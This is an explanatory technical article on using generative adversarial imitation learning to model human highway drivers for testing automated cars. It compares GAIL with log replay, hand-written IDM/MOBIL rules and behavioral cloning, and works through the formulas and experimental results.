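# Adversarial imitation for modeling human drivers in traffic simulation

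## Why simulate human drivers, and how can a program learn to drive like one?

Adversarial imitation is a method for training a program to behave like people when nobody can write down the rules they follow. In traffic simulation, it produces a driver model, a program that decides how a simulated human-driven car accelerates and steers. Training uses two neural networks. One drives the simulated car, and the other learns to distinguish that driving from recordings of human drivers. The first network receives a reward whenever the second classifies its driving as human. The general technique, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), dates from 2016. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues first applied it to highway driving in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017).

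Developers of automated cars test them in simulation, where the surrounding traffic has to react as people would, so they need models of human drivers. Adversarial imitation also bears on the wider AI safety question of whether a machine can learn human standards of conduct from examples when people cannot state those standards themselves. Driving is a convenient test case because, as Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, drivers find it hard to describe what they are trading off on the road, and harder still to write it as a formula.

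### Why road testing is too slow

Fatal crashes are rare per mile, so it takes an enormous number of miles to measure how often they happen. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how many. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet of automated cars drives *n* miles without a single death, one can claim with confidence *C* that it is at least as safe as that once

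$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)},$$

where *R* is the probability of getting through one mile without a death at the human rate. For 95% confidence the answer is 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths at all. To estimate the fleet's actual death rate to within 20%, if that rate is close to the human one, the testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years.

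Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the robotaxi company's total at more than 200 million miles, still short of RAND's minimum for fatalities. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to assess them. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) quotes Waymo's own figure that, over 127 million miles, its cars had ten times fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers.

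Another drawback of road miles is that somebody has to drive them before anyone knows whether the car is safe. *Data-driven Traffic Simulation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compares the alternatives. An immature system on a public road endangers other people. A test track is safer but lacks the unpredictability of real traffic. Human volunteers in a driving simulator are expensive and may drive differently because they know someone is watching. A fully simulated road avoids these problems and lets testers rerun the same scene after every software change. It also supplies rare events, such as Waymo's example of a car suddenly cutting across three freeway lanes. Waymo says it has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation.

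### Replaying recorded traffic

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recording. In this method, called log replay, the simulator moves every surrounding car along its recorded path, whatever the tested car does. The traffic is as realistic as the recording as long as the tested car repeats what the original driver did.

Replay becomes unrealistic when the tested car behaves differently from the car it replaces. Suppose a recording shows two cars traveling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with 36 m between them, and the tested car takes the place of the one in front. The human driver held a steady speed, but the tested car brakes gently, at 2 m/s². The replayed car behind it does not slow down. After *t* seconds it has closed the gap by *t*² meters, so it hits the tested car after six seconds. A human driver would have had ample time to brake, so the crash is not evidence of a fault in the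 tested car. Replay can also make the tested car look better than it is, for instance when a replayed car makes room for it to merge even though it did nothing to prompt this.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly replay fails in scenes where other drivers have to react. The researchers took recorded scenes from nuPlan, a public driving dataset, gave the tested car a new but drivable path with a different turn, lane or speed, and replayed the neighboring cars unchanged. At least one neighbor collided with the tested car in 83.46% of the 2,636 scenes, and in 98.14% some pair came within half a second of colliding. These figures do not apply to ordinary testing, because the researchers deliberately kept scenes in which a replayed neighbor would come into conflict with the tested car. Under replay, an average of 0.98 neighbors per scene were at fault in a collision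 with the tested car. With the better learned traffic models, whose cars react, the average fell to about 0.14, so other drivers could have avoided most of these crashes.

### Hand-written drivers

Traffic engineers were writing reactive drivers by hand long before neural networks became practical for the job. The standard rule for following another car is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, published in 2000 to reproduce the jams they had observed on German freeways. It computes a car's acceleration from three quantities: its speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δ*v*, which is positive when the gap is shrinking:

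$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

The first two terms in the bracket describe an empty road, where the car accelerates at up to *a* and accelerates less as it nears its desired speed *v*₀. The last term brakes the car when the gap falls below the desired gap *s*\*. This gap is the sum of a standstill distance *s*₀, a following distance that grows with speed at a rate set by the time gap *T*, and an extra margin for closing in on a slower car. The parameter *b* is a comfortable braking rate.

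Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give values for a "normal" driver: *v*₀ = 120 km/h, *T* = 1.5 s, *s*₀ = 2 m, *a* = 1.4 m/s² and *b* = 2 m/s². If this driver is travelling at 25 m/s, 60 m behind a car doing 20 m/s, the desired gap is 2 + 37.5 + 37.4 = 76.9 m. This is larger than the actual gap, so the driver brakes mildly, with an acceleration of 1.4 × (1 − 0.32 − 1.64) ≈ −1.3 m/s². If the car ahead were also doing 25 m/s, the desired gap would be only 39.5 m, and at the original 60 m gap the driver would speed up slightly. With the slower car only 40 m ahead, the braking rises to 4.2 m/s².

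The closing-speed term keeps the model from crashing. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v* and distance *s* needs a constant deceleration of *k* = *v*²/(2*s*) to stop in time. At high speed the IDM brakes at roughly *k*²/*b*, where *b* is the comfortable deceleration. While *k* is below *b*, this is less than the car needs, but it can still brake harder later. Once *k* exceeds *b*, the model brakes harder than necessary until *k* falls back to *b*.

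The car-following model is usually paired with MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes"), which decides when a driver changes lanes. MOBIL applies two tests, using the accelerations that the car-following model predicts. First, the change must be safe, meaning that the new follower in the target lane must not have to brake harder than about 4 m/s². Second, the driver's gain in acceleration must exceed the neighbors' loss multiplied by a "politeness factor". A driver with a politeness factor of zero ignores the neighbors' loss, and a driver with a factor of one gives it the same weight as his or her own gain.

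These rules take little computing power, are easy to inspect, and reproduce the large-scale behavior of traffic well, including the stop-and-go waves that travel backward along a freeway. But they struggle to reproduce the range of behavior that individual drivers show on real roads, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). Changing the parameters captures some of that range, and Kesting and colleagues use separate settings for timid drivers, aggressive drivers and trucks. Each simulated driver still responds to a given situation in the same way every time, unless the modeler adds noise. Kesting and colleagues also acknowledge that models of this kind assume rational drivers programmed to avoid collisions, and that the crashes that do occur in them can't be used to explain or predict real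 ones. This seriously limits their use for studying how an automated car copes with other people's mistakes.

### Recordings of human driving

The alternative is to learn the reactions from data. A state is the situation at one moment, described by the car's speed, its position in the lane, and the distances and relative speeds of its neighbors. An action is what the driver does next, which in the highway studies means an acceleration and a rate of turning. A policy, written π(*a* | *s*), is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. It uses probabilities because a person may act differently at different times even when the scene looks the same. Here the policy is a neural network. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from a human driver.

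The original experiments took their demonstrations from the Next Generation Simulation program (NGSIM), a public set of US highway recordings. Kuefler and colleagues used two of its sites. The one on US Highway 101 in Los Angeles covers about 640 m of road, with five main lanes and a sixth for cars entering and leaving. The other covers about 500 m of Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area, with an on-ramp and six main lanes, one of them reserved for high-occupancy vehicles. The recordings cover 45 minutes at each site, at ten frames a second. Traffic goes from free-flowing to fully congested, so they contain much merging and yielding. However, each driver is in view only briefly. At 25 m/s, a car crosses the Los Angeles section in about 26 seconds. The recorded positions contain measurement errors, so the researchers smoothed them before training.

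Later datasets use drone footage shot from directly above the road. The highD dataset (2018) covers German highway traffic, and its successor exiD (2022) focuses on highway entries and exits, where drivers have to negotiate with each other more.

To judge a driver model, researchers place it in a recorded scene, let it drive, and compare the result with what the humans did. Kuefler and colleagues did this with 1,000 ten-second scenes and ran each one 20 times, since a policy with random actions drives a little differently on every run. The measures they used recur in most of the later work:

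- Collision rate is the fraction of runs in which the simulated car hits another.
- Off-road rate is the share of time that the car spends off the road. Kuefler and colleagues reported it as a duration, the average number of time steps per run that a car spent more than 1 m beyond the outer road marking.
- Hard-brake rate is how often the driver brakes harder than 3 m/s², that is, with an acceleration below −3 m/s². It picks up dangerous moments that stop short of a crash.
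- Position error is the distance between the simulated car and the real one after a given time. It is the square root of the mean squared distance over all scenes and runs, and researchers plot it against time to see how fast a model goes astray.
- Divergence compares whole distributions, such as all the speeds or accelerations in the simulation against all those in the recording. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two histograms with shares *p* and *q* in each bin, it is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the bins, and it is zero when the histograms are identical.

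Researchers also look at emergent properties, features of traffic that no part of the training objective names. The lane-change rate is the usual example.

None of these measures is enough alone. Position error penalizes a simulated driver who changes lane a few seconds earlier than the real one did, even if many people would have done the same. Divergence can miss very bad driving. One baseline in the 2017 experiments drew its accelerations and turn rates from a single fixed bell curve, regardless of the road. It crashed often, yet it matched the human distributions very well on everything except jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The collision rates in these experiments are also flawed, because the surrounding cars were largely replayed from the recording. Kuefler and colleagues made those cars brake when a rear-end collision was imminent, but the cars still failed to respond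 properly in other cases. Even the driver built from IDM and MOBIL, which should not crash, had collisions. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for estimating how often any of them would crash in traffic that reacts to them.

### Behavioral cloning and covariate shift

The most direct way to learn from demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which treats driving as a prediction problem. From *N* recorded pairs of state *sᵢ* and human action *aᵢ*, the program adjusts the parameters θ of its policy to minimize the average loss

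$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),a_i\big).$$

The loss ℓ is a penalty for predicting the wrong action. It can be the squared difference between the predicted and actual acceleration or, for a policy that outputs probabilities, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the human's action. In 1989, a system called ALVINN used this approach to map camera and rangefinder inputs to steering. The approach is simple, needs no simulator for training, and works well for narrow tasks like following a car in one lane, where the recordings cover nearly every situation that can come up.

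Its weakness is that the average covers only states that human drivers visited. If a cloned policy steers slightly wrong, so that the car points half a degree to the right of the lane, then at 25 m/s the car drifts about 20 cm sideways every second. An error this small hardly changes the loss, but five seconds later the car is more than a meter off course and heading for the shoulder. The human drivers in the recordings corrected such drifts early, so the data contain almost no examples of a car near the road edge and pointing outward, or of how to recover from there. The policy has to extrapolate, and a poor action takes the car further from anything in the data, where the next action is likely to be worse.

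Statisticians call this mismatch between training conditions and conditions of use covariate shift, and the resulting chain of mistakes is called cascading errors. Kuefler and colleagues note that cloned models of general highway driving had predicted accurately only a few seconds ahead. They also found a related problem with policies that received the previous action as an input. These policies relied on it too heavily and made too little use of the other information about the road. Replacing that input with random noise early in training did not solve the problem, so the researchers left the previous action out.

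The occupancy measure makes the mismatch precise. It describes how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later moments counting for less:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

Here *P* is the probability of being in state *s* at step *t* when π is driving, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a state seven seconds ahead counts about half as much as the present one. Behavioral cloning fits the human's actions in states drawn from the human's occupancy measure. When the learned policy drives, the states come from its own occupancy measure, and behavioral cloning does not train the policy to make the two measures match.

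The occupancy measure is a natural target for imitation because it also determines a policy's expected total cost, whatever costs are assigned to state-action pairs such as tailgating or swerving sharply. A learned driver with the same occupancy measure as the human would therefore do exactly as well as the human under any such costs, including the true ones, which nobody knows how to write down.

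Covariate shift persists even with large modern datasets. SMART, one of the traffic models that Zhang and colleagues tested, learns to predict the next short piece of each car's path, much as a language model predicts the next word. When SMART controlled every car in the scene, including the one being tested, an average of 0.0125 neighbors per scene collided with that car. When the tested car instead followed its own path away from the recording, the average rose to 0.142. The researchers attributed the rise to situations outside the training data. Part of it must have a simpler cause, since a model that controls every car can coordinate them, and the new paths were chosen to create conflicts. Even so, a model that fits the recordings closely drove much worse once the traffic departed from them.

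One remedy is to collect the missing examples with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy drives for a while, a human expert labels the states it reached with the right actions, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. This requires an expert who is available throughout training, so it can't be done with the drivers recorded by the NGSIM cameras. The other remedy is closed-loop training, in which the policy learns while driving in a simulator, where its actions affect the situations it meets next. It can then learn to recover when it drifts toward the road edge. But those situations have no recorded human action to copy, so the policy needs a reward to learn from. A hand-written reward would have to weigh a hard brake against a late merge as people do, and no one knows how to specify that. GAIL bases the reward on a classifier's estimate of how human the driving looks.

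## How does adversarial imitation train one highway driver?

GAIL's central idea comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network makes images while a second, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaces the image generator with a policy, so the discriminator judges pairs of state and action instead of images. Older inverse reinforcement learning methods used demonstrations to find a reward function that would make the human's behavior optimal. Many of them had to train a whole policy each time they revised the reward function, whereas GAIL adjusts the policy and the reward together in small steps.

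### One round of training

Training repeats four steps, usually many hundreds of times:

1. The simulator places a car in a recorded scene and the current policy drives it for several seconds. The program stores every state and the action that the policy took there.
2. The discriminator receives a mixture of these simulated pairs and pairs from the human recordings. For each pair it outputs a number *D*(*s*, *a*) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a human produced the pair. A training step raises *D* on the human pairs and lowers it on the simulated ones.
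3. The program converts the score of each simulated pair into a reward.
4. The policy changes slightly, so that actions followed by high total reward become more probable. The changed policy then drives a new set of scenes.

In its basic form, this procedure gives the policy information about human driving only through the discriminator's score, never by showing it what the human did in a given scene. The standard behind that score changes during training. If the policy swerves wildly at the start, the discriminator can use the swerving to detect it. Once the policy drives straight, the discriminator has to rely on something subtler, such as following too closely. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise describes how improving the policy makes it harder to detect, while improving the discriminator makes reward harder to earn.

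### The objective and the reward

Both networks work on a single quantity, which the discriminator tries to raise and the policy tries to lower:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{human}}\big[\log D_\psi(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\big(1-D_\psi(s,a)\big)\big].$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, ψ for the discriminator's, and 𝔼 for an average over the pairs named beneath it. Ho and Ermon's discriminator gives high scores to the policy's pairs. The formulas here follow Kuefler and colleagues, who reversed the sign so that a high *D* means human. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A human pair with a score of 0.9 contributes −0.11, and one with a score of 0.01 contributes −4.6. If the discriminator can't tell the policy's pairs from human ones, its best score is 0.5 for every pair, and the objective equals 2 log 0.5 ≈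 −1.39.

Kuefler and colleagues computed the surrogate reward for each simulated pair as

$$\tilde r(s,a)=-\log\big(1-D_\psi(s,a)\big).$$

The score behind this reward has a simple meaning. For a given policy, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)}{\rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

where ρ is the occupancy measure. The score therefore depends only on how often humans visit the pair compared with the policy. Some later systems turn the same score into a different reward. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, use log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which is negative whenever the discriminator leans towards "simulated".

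| Score *D* | How often humans visit the pair | −log(1 − *D*) | log *D* − log(1 − *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one-ninth as often as the policy | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | as often as the policy | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | nine times as often as the policy | 2.30 | 2.20 |

Because the score is a ratio, the policy can't succeed by finding one typically human maneuver and repeating it. If human drivers change lanes more often than the policy does, lane changes earn high rewards, and the policy makes more of them. Once it makes too many, the discriminator learns to associate frequent lane changes with simulated driving, and the reward for them falls.

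The reward formula affects how well training goes, even when the discriminator is the same. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that −log(1 − *D*) gives too much reward for bad behavior. In their experiments, near-random actions scored around 0.12, which the formula turns into a reward of about 0.13. They used a language model to search for alternatives and found a function that gives almost no reward at that score. On average, it trained better policies than GAIL's formula on a set of simple video games and simulated robots. They did not test it on driving.

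### Why the reward helps where the recordings run out

With the best possible discriminator, the objective equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the human's occupancy measure and the policy's. This divergence is zero only when the two are identical, so the policy must visit every situation and take every action as often as humans do to reach the minimum. Ho and Ermon also point out that a perfect match with the recordings themselves would be undesirable, because a finite dataset leaves out most of the situations a human could meet, and the policy would be forbidden from ever entering them. A neural discriminator reduces this problem because it tends to give similar scores to similar situations. The theory assumes an ideal discriminator and a policy that reaches the true minimum, and real training only approximates both.

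Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, split the ratio behind the score into two factors:

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{human}}(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\times\frac{\rho_{\text{human}}(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)}.$$

The left-hand factor compares the actions that the human and the policy take in a given state, which is all that behavioral cloning trains. The right-hand factor compares how often they reach that state. Suppose a policy ends up at the road edge ten times as often as people do, but steers there exactly as a person would. The factors are 1 and 0.1, so *D* is about 0.09 and the reward is about 0.10, compared with 0.69 for a state-action pair that the human and the policy visit equally often. The policy loses reward because it is at the road edge too often, even though its steering matches a person's.

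If the recordings contain no cars at the road edge, an ideal discriminator gives every action there a score near zero, so these scores don't show the policy how to get back. The policy has to learn that from later rewards. Suppose every action near the edge scores 0.1, and steering back returns the car to ordinary driving, with a score of 0.5, after one second. At ten steps a second, and ignoring discounting, the car collects a total reward of about 29 over the next five seconds if it steers back and about 5 if it stays where it is. Reinforcement learning favors the larger total, so the policy can learn a recovery that no recorded driver demonstrated.

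Errors can also accumulate more slowly with GAIL than with cloning. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) cites theoretical results that cloning's worst-case error grows with the square of the length of a drive, while GAIL's grows in proportion to the length. Doubling the length could thus quadruple cloning's worst-case error but only double GAIL's.

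### The 2017 highway driver

Kuefler and colleagues gave their policy 51 numbers at each step. Eight describe the car and its lane: speed, length, width, distance from the lane center, heading relative to the lane, lane curvature, and the distances to the left and right lane markings. Another 40 come from 20 simulated beams, spaced evenly around the car and reaching up to 100 m. Each beam measures the distance to the first vehicle it hits and how fast that distance is changing. The remaining three are flags that switch from zero to one when the car crashes, leaves the road or drives backward.

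The flags encode some of the designers' knowledge of driving. They carry no penalty themselves, but the discriminator sees the same state as the policy. Because recorded drivers hardly ever crash or reverse on a freeway, the discriminator can easily learn that a raised flag indicates a simulated car.

The network outputs a mean and a variance for each of two actions, acceleration and turn rate, and the simulator draws each action at random from the resulting bell curve. The simulator then moves the car according to a bicycle model, simple equations in which a vehicle travels where its wheels point and can't slide sideways. A run lasts 100 steps, or ten seconds, and stops early if the car crashes, leaves the road or reverses. Since every step earns a positive reward, stopping early reduces the policy's total reward, which in itself discourages crashes.

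One version of the policy had five ordinary layers, shrinking from 256 units to 32, and a recurrent layer of 32 gated units that carries information from one step to the next. This memory matters because the beams are 18 degrees apart and miss a good deal. If one beam points straight ahead, for example, a car 30 m in front in the neighboring lane falls between two beams. A policy without memory would have no information about this car once it slipped out of a beam. The researchers also trained networks without the recurrent layer, and trained both types by cloning as well as by GAIL, to separate the effect of memory from that of the training method.

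The inputs do not include the car's previous action. Policies that received it had relied on it too heavily, probably because people change their acceleration and steering little in a tenth of a second. A network can therefore nearly always predict the next action well by repeating the last one, without using any information about the road.

### Improving the policy by trial

The discriminator is easy to train because its parameters appear directly in the objective, so calculus gives the direction of improvement. The policy's parameters affect the objective only through the situations the car gets into, which a simulator generates. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe GAIL as treating this simulator as a black box that returns the next state but not how a small change in steering would have altered it.

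Reinforcement learning gets around this by trying many actions and seeing which turn out well. After collecting *M* steps of driving, it changes the parameters in the direction

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}A(s_k,a_k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k).$$

The advantage *A* estimates how much more reward followed this action than usually follows from the same state. The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make the action more probable. On a bend to the left, for example, some randomly drawn turn rates will be slightly too small and others will keep the car in its lane. The turn rates that keep the car in its lane lead to more reward, so the bell curve shifts towards them.

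The estimate is noisy because the reward collected over the next few seconds depends on dozens of later random actions, so a good correction may look bad because a poor one followed it. Kuefler and colleagues therefore used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy's action probabilities, as measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies. This limits the damage from a misleading batch of runs. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) give another reason for choosing TRPO: the reward changes during training as the discriminator learns.

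Ho and Ermon had tested GAIL on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a simulated humanoid run. The experts were programs trained on each task's true reward, so they could measure exactly how well GAIL imitated them. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. It matched the expert on the humanoid task, where cloning never exceeded 60%. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. These tests were easier than highway driving in one respect, because each had a single consistent expert, while the freeway recordings mix many people with different habits.

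GAIL needed fewer demonstrations but a great deal of simulation, about as much as training the experts from the true reward had taken. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to shorten the simulation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *DecompGAIL*, whose traffic model still uses the objective and the −log(1 − *D*) reward given above. They clone first because practicing in the simulator takes more computation than learning from recordings, then continue with adversarial training. Like Konstantinidis and colleagues, they replace TRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler way of keeping each update small.

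### Gradients through the simulator

The equations that move a car in a simulator are known, and a program can differentiate them. Model-based GAIL (MGAIL), which Baram and colleagues introduced, uses the derivatives to calculate how the policy should change instead of estimating the change from trial runs.

Suppose a car is to the right of its lane center. Because the discriminator is a neural network, the program can compute its slope, and might find that *D* would rise by 0.2 for each meter the car moved left. The program then uses the equations of motion to calculate how steering changes the car's position. At 25 m/s, turning left by an extra 0.1 radians per second for a tenth of a second changes the heading by 0.01 radians, which puts the car half a meter further left two seconds later. Multiplying that half meter by 0.2 per meter shows that the steering change would raise the later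 score by about 0.1. With the trial-based method, the program would have had to estimate this effect by comparing many noisy runs.

In general, if *f* is the rule that gives the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the program applies

$$\frac{dD}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}\frac{da}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial D}{\partial s}\frac{ds}{d\theta},\qquad \frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}$$

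step by step, so that a low score late in the drive corrects the actions that led to it. Random actions would normally block the calculation, since nobody can differentiate a dice roll. MGAIL avoids this by writing the action as *a* = μ(*s*) + ξσ(*s*), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the network outputs and ξ is a random number drawn separately. With ξ held fixed, the action is a smooth function of the network's parameters.

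Baram and colleagues tried the method on two simulated robots and compared it with Ho and Ermon's published results. With four demonstrations of a walking robot, the method averaged a total reward of 6,916, against 4,878 for ordinary GAIL and 32 for cloning. With 25 demonstrations, its advantage over GAIL was small, 7,070 against 6,832. On a hopping robot, the two adversarial methods scored similarly throughout. Baram and colleagues had to learn *f* from data, and they warn that an inaccurate *f* produces noisy gradients because its errors multiply from step to step.

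This is less of a concern in driving, where the designer can write *f* down. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied MGAIL to the NGSIM freeway recordings, with the same −log(1 − *D*) reward. They trained several policies and fitted a probability distribution to their parameters, so that they could draw a slightly different driver for each simulation. At Waymo, Bronstein, Kuefler and colleagues trained a planner for an automated car on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. In their *f*, the action is the change in the car's state, so the next state is *s* + *a*. This rule is easy to differentiate but allows movements that no real car could make, so the policy has to learn from the data to avoid them. The researchers combined the adversarial loss with a cloning loss, which worked better than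 either alone.

### The Wasserstein critic

GAIL trains the policy poorly when the discriminator becomes too good. Suppose the discriminator recognizes every simulated pair, scoring a bad one 0.001 and a much better one 0.01. The rewards are then about 0.001 and 0.01, a difference too small to guide the policy well. In MGAIL, which follows the discriminator's slope, the signal disappears for a similar reason. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) traced the problem to the Jensen–Shannon divergence and proposed using the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

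*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance on distributions that each consist of a single point. In a driving version of this example, every human car sits on the lane center and every simulated car sits *t* meters to the right. A perfect discriminator separates them as easily at one centimeter as at one meter, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same at both distances and doesn't reward the policy for moving closer. The Wasserstein distance is *t*, which shrinks steadily as the simulated cars approach the center. Real drivers don't all hold the same position, but a network with dozens of inputs can often find a combination of inputs that separates human cars from simulated ones.

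Bhattacharyya and colleagues adopted this measure in their 2018 work on traffic with many learned drivers. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{human}}\big[D_\psi(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D_\psi(s,a)\big].$$

The network *D* is now called a critic, and it can output any number instead of a probability. A high score still means human. The critic is trained to make the average gap between human and simulated scores as large as possible. Without a restriction, it could do this by multiplying all its scores by a thousand, so the theory requires that the score change by at most one unit for each unit of distance between two pairs. Under that limit, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance. The researchers enforced the limit approximately with a gradient penalty, which increases the critic's loss when its slopes are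 the wrong size.

The score serves as the reward. Because a raw score has no natural zero or scale, Bhattacharyya and colleagues shifted and rescaled the rewards to an average of zero and a variance of one before each policy update. They trained the critic for 40 passes for every pass of the policy. More training makes the critic's gradients more reliable, according to *Wasserstein GAN*, whereas so much training would risk wiping out the signal from an ordinary discriminator. To make training steadier, they also kept samples from the three most recent rounds of driving in the critic's training data. They report that the change yielded better policies in practice.

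One can also read the new objective as a search over reward functions. The critic is trained to find the reward under which humans outperform the policy by the widest margin, and the policy is then trained to close that gap. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain in their 2020 overview that this is an old idea called apprenticeship learning. Earlier versions considered only weighted sums of hand-chosen features, such as speed or distance to the next car, and failed when people cared about something else. A neural critic can represent a much wider range of reward functions.

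Sources disagree about how far the critic prevents mode collapse, a failure in which the learner reproduces only part of the variety in its data, as a driver model would if it never changed lanes. *Wasserstein GAN* maintained that training the critic to its optimum makes mode collapse impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that the Wasserstein distance does not remove mode collapse, and that nothing guarantees a neural critic will find the optimum. A 2021 paper goes further in its title, *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. The case for using the critic in driver models therefore rests more on the policies it produces than on the theory behind it.

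## Does it crash and leave the road less often than behavioral cloning?

In three studies that tried both methods on recorded traffic, adversarially trained drivers crashed and left the road less often than cloned ones. The discriminator is one possible reason. Two others are that GAIL lets the policy practice in a simulator, which cloning does not, and that its original form rewards the policy for every step before a crash. In the most careful of the three comparisons, by researchers at Bosch, practice accounted for most of the safety gain, and the discriminator mainly made the driving more realistic.

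### The 2017 test

Kuefler and colleagues compared seven drivers on their 1,000 ten-second scenes, with 20 runs per scene. Four were the neural networks, with and without memory, each trained by either cloning or GAIL. The fifth was mixture regression, an older form of cloning that had already worked well in drives on real roads. It describes the recorded situations and actions with a weighted sum of bell curves, then draws its actions from the curves that fit the current situation. The last two were the fixed bell curve that ignores the road and the hand-written driver built from IDM and MOBIL, with a little noise added to make its runs differ.

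GAIL had the lowest crash and off-road rates of all the learned drivers. The researchers published their results as charts without exact values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. The difference stood out most in staying on the road, which only the GAIL policies and the hand-written driver did for long stretches. The GAIL policy with memory also came closest to the human lane-change rate, but it braked hard less often than people do. Mixture regression did about as well as the cloned networks.

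Memory improved the GAIL policy but mostly didn't help the cloned one. If cloned drivers crashed mainly because they lost track of cars between the sensor beams, memory should have helped them too. Kuefler and colleagues concluded that memory alone can't prevent cascading errors.

For about the first two seconds, the cloned network without memory predicted the car's position more accurately than any other driver model. Its errors then began to accumulate, which is the pattern covariate shift would produce. Cloning is therefore a reasonable choice for forecasting a car's next second or two, but a traffic simulation has to run for longer.

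### Crashes with replayed cars

The crash rates are harder to interpret than the off-road rates because the surrounding cars mostly replayed their recorded movements. They braked if the Intelligent Driver Model computed a deceleration above 2 m/s², which prevented many rear-end collisions. But a replayed car changing lanes could still hit a tested car that wasn't in that position in the recording. Kuefler and colleagues acknowledge that this made the collision count artificially high.

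The hand-written driver, a rule designed to avoid collisions, crashed about as often as the GAIL policy with memory. Many of the crashes probably happened because the other cars could not react, as the researchers suggest. If so, the test can't show which of the two drivers is safer. The hand-written driver was also a weak standard of safety. Its desired gap was the distance covered in half a second plus one meter, or 13.5 m at 25 m/s. The "normal" driver of Kesting and colleagues would want 39.5 m at that speed, which would leave much more room to deal with a surprise.

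GAIL's ranking above cloning is more secure because both faced the same replayed cars, but replay may have distorted the size of the gap in either direction. Unavoidable crashes add to both rates and make the ratio between them look smaller. But a driver that strays further from the recorded path meets more cars that fail to make room for it, so real drivers might have prevented some of the cloned policies' crashes. GAIL also had the advantage of training in the simulator used for the test, where it could learn to cope with artificial traffic that the cloned policies had never encountered. The off-road result is stronger evidence because the position of the road's edge doesn't depend on what the other cars do.

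### The reward for not crashing

GAIL's reward formula may explain part of its success. Every step earns a positive reward and a crash ends the run, so the policy is rewarded for avoiding crashes even if the discriminator can't tell human driving from the policy's. For example, if the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, a car that completes all 100 steps collects a total reward of 69, ignoring discounting, while one that crashes after 30 steps collects 21.

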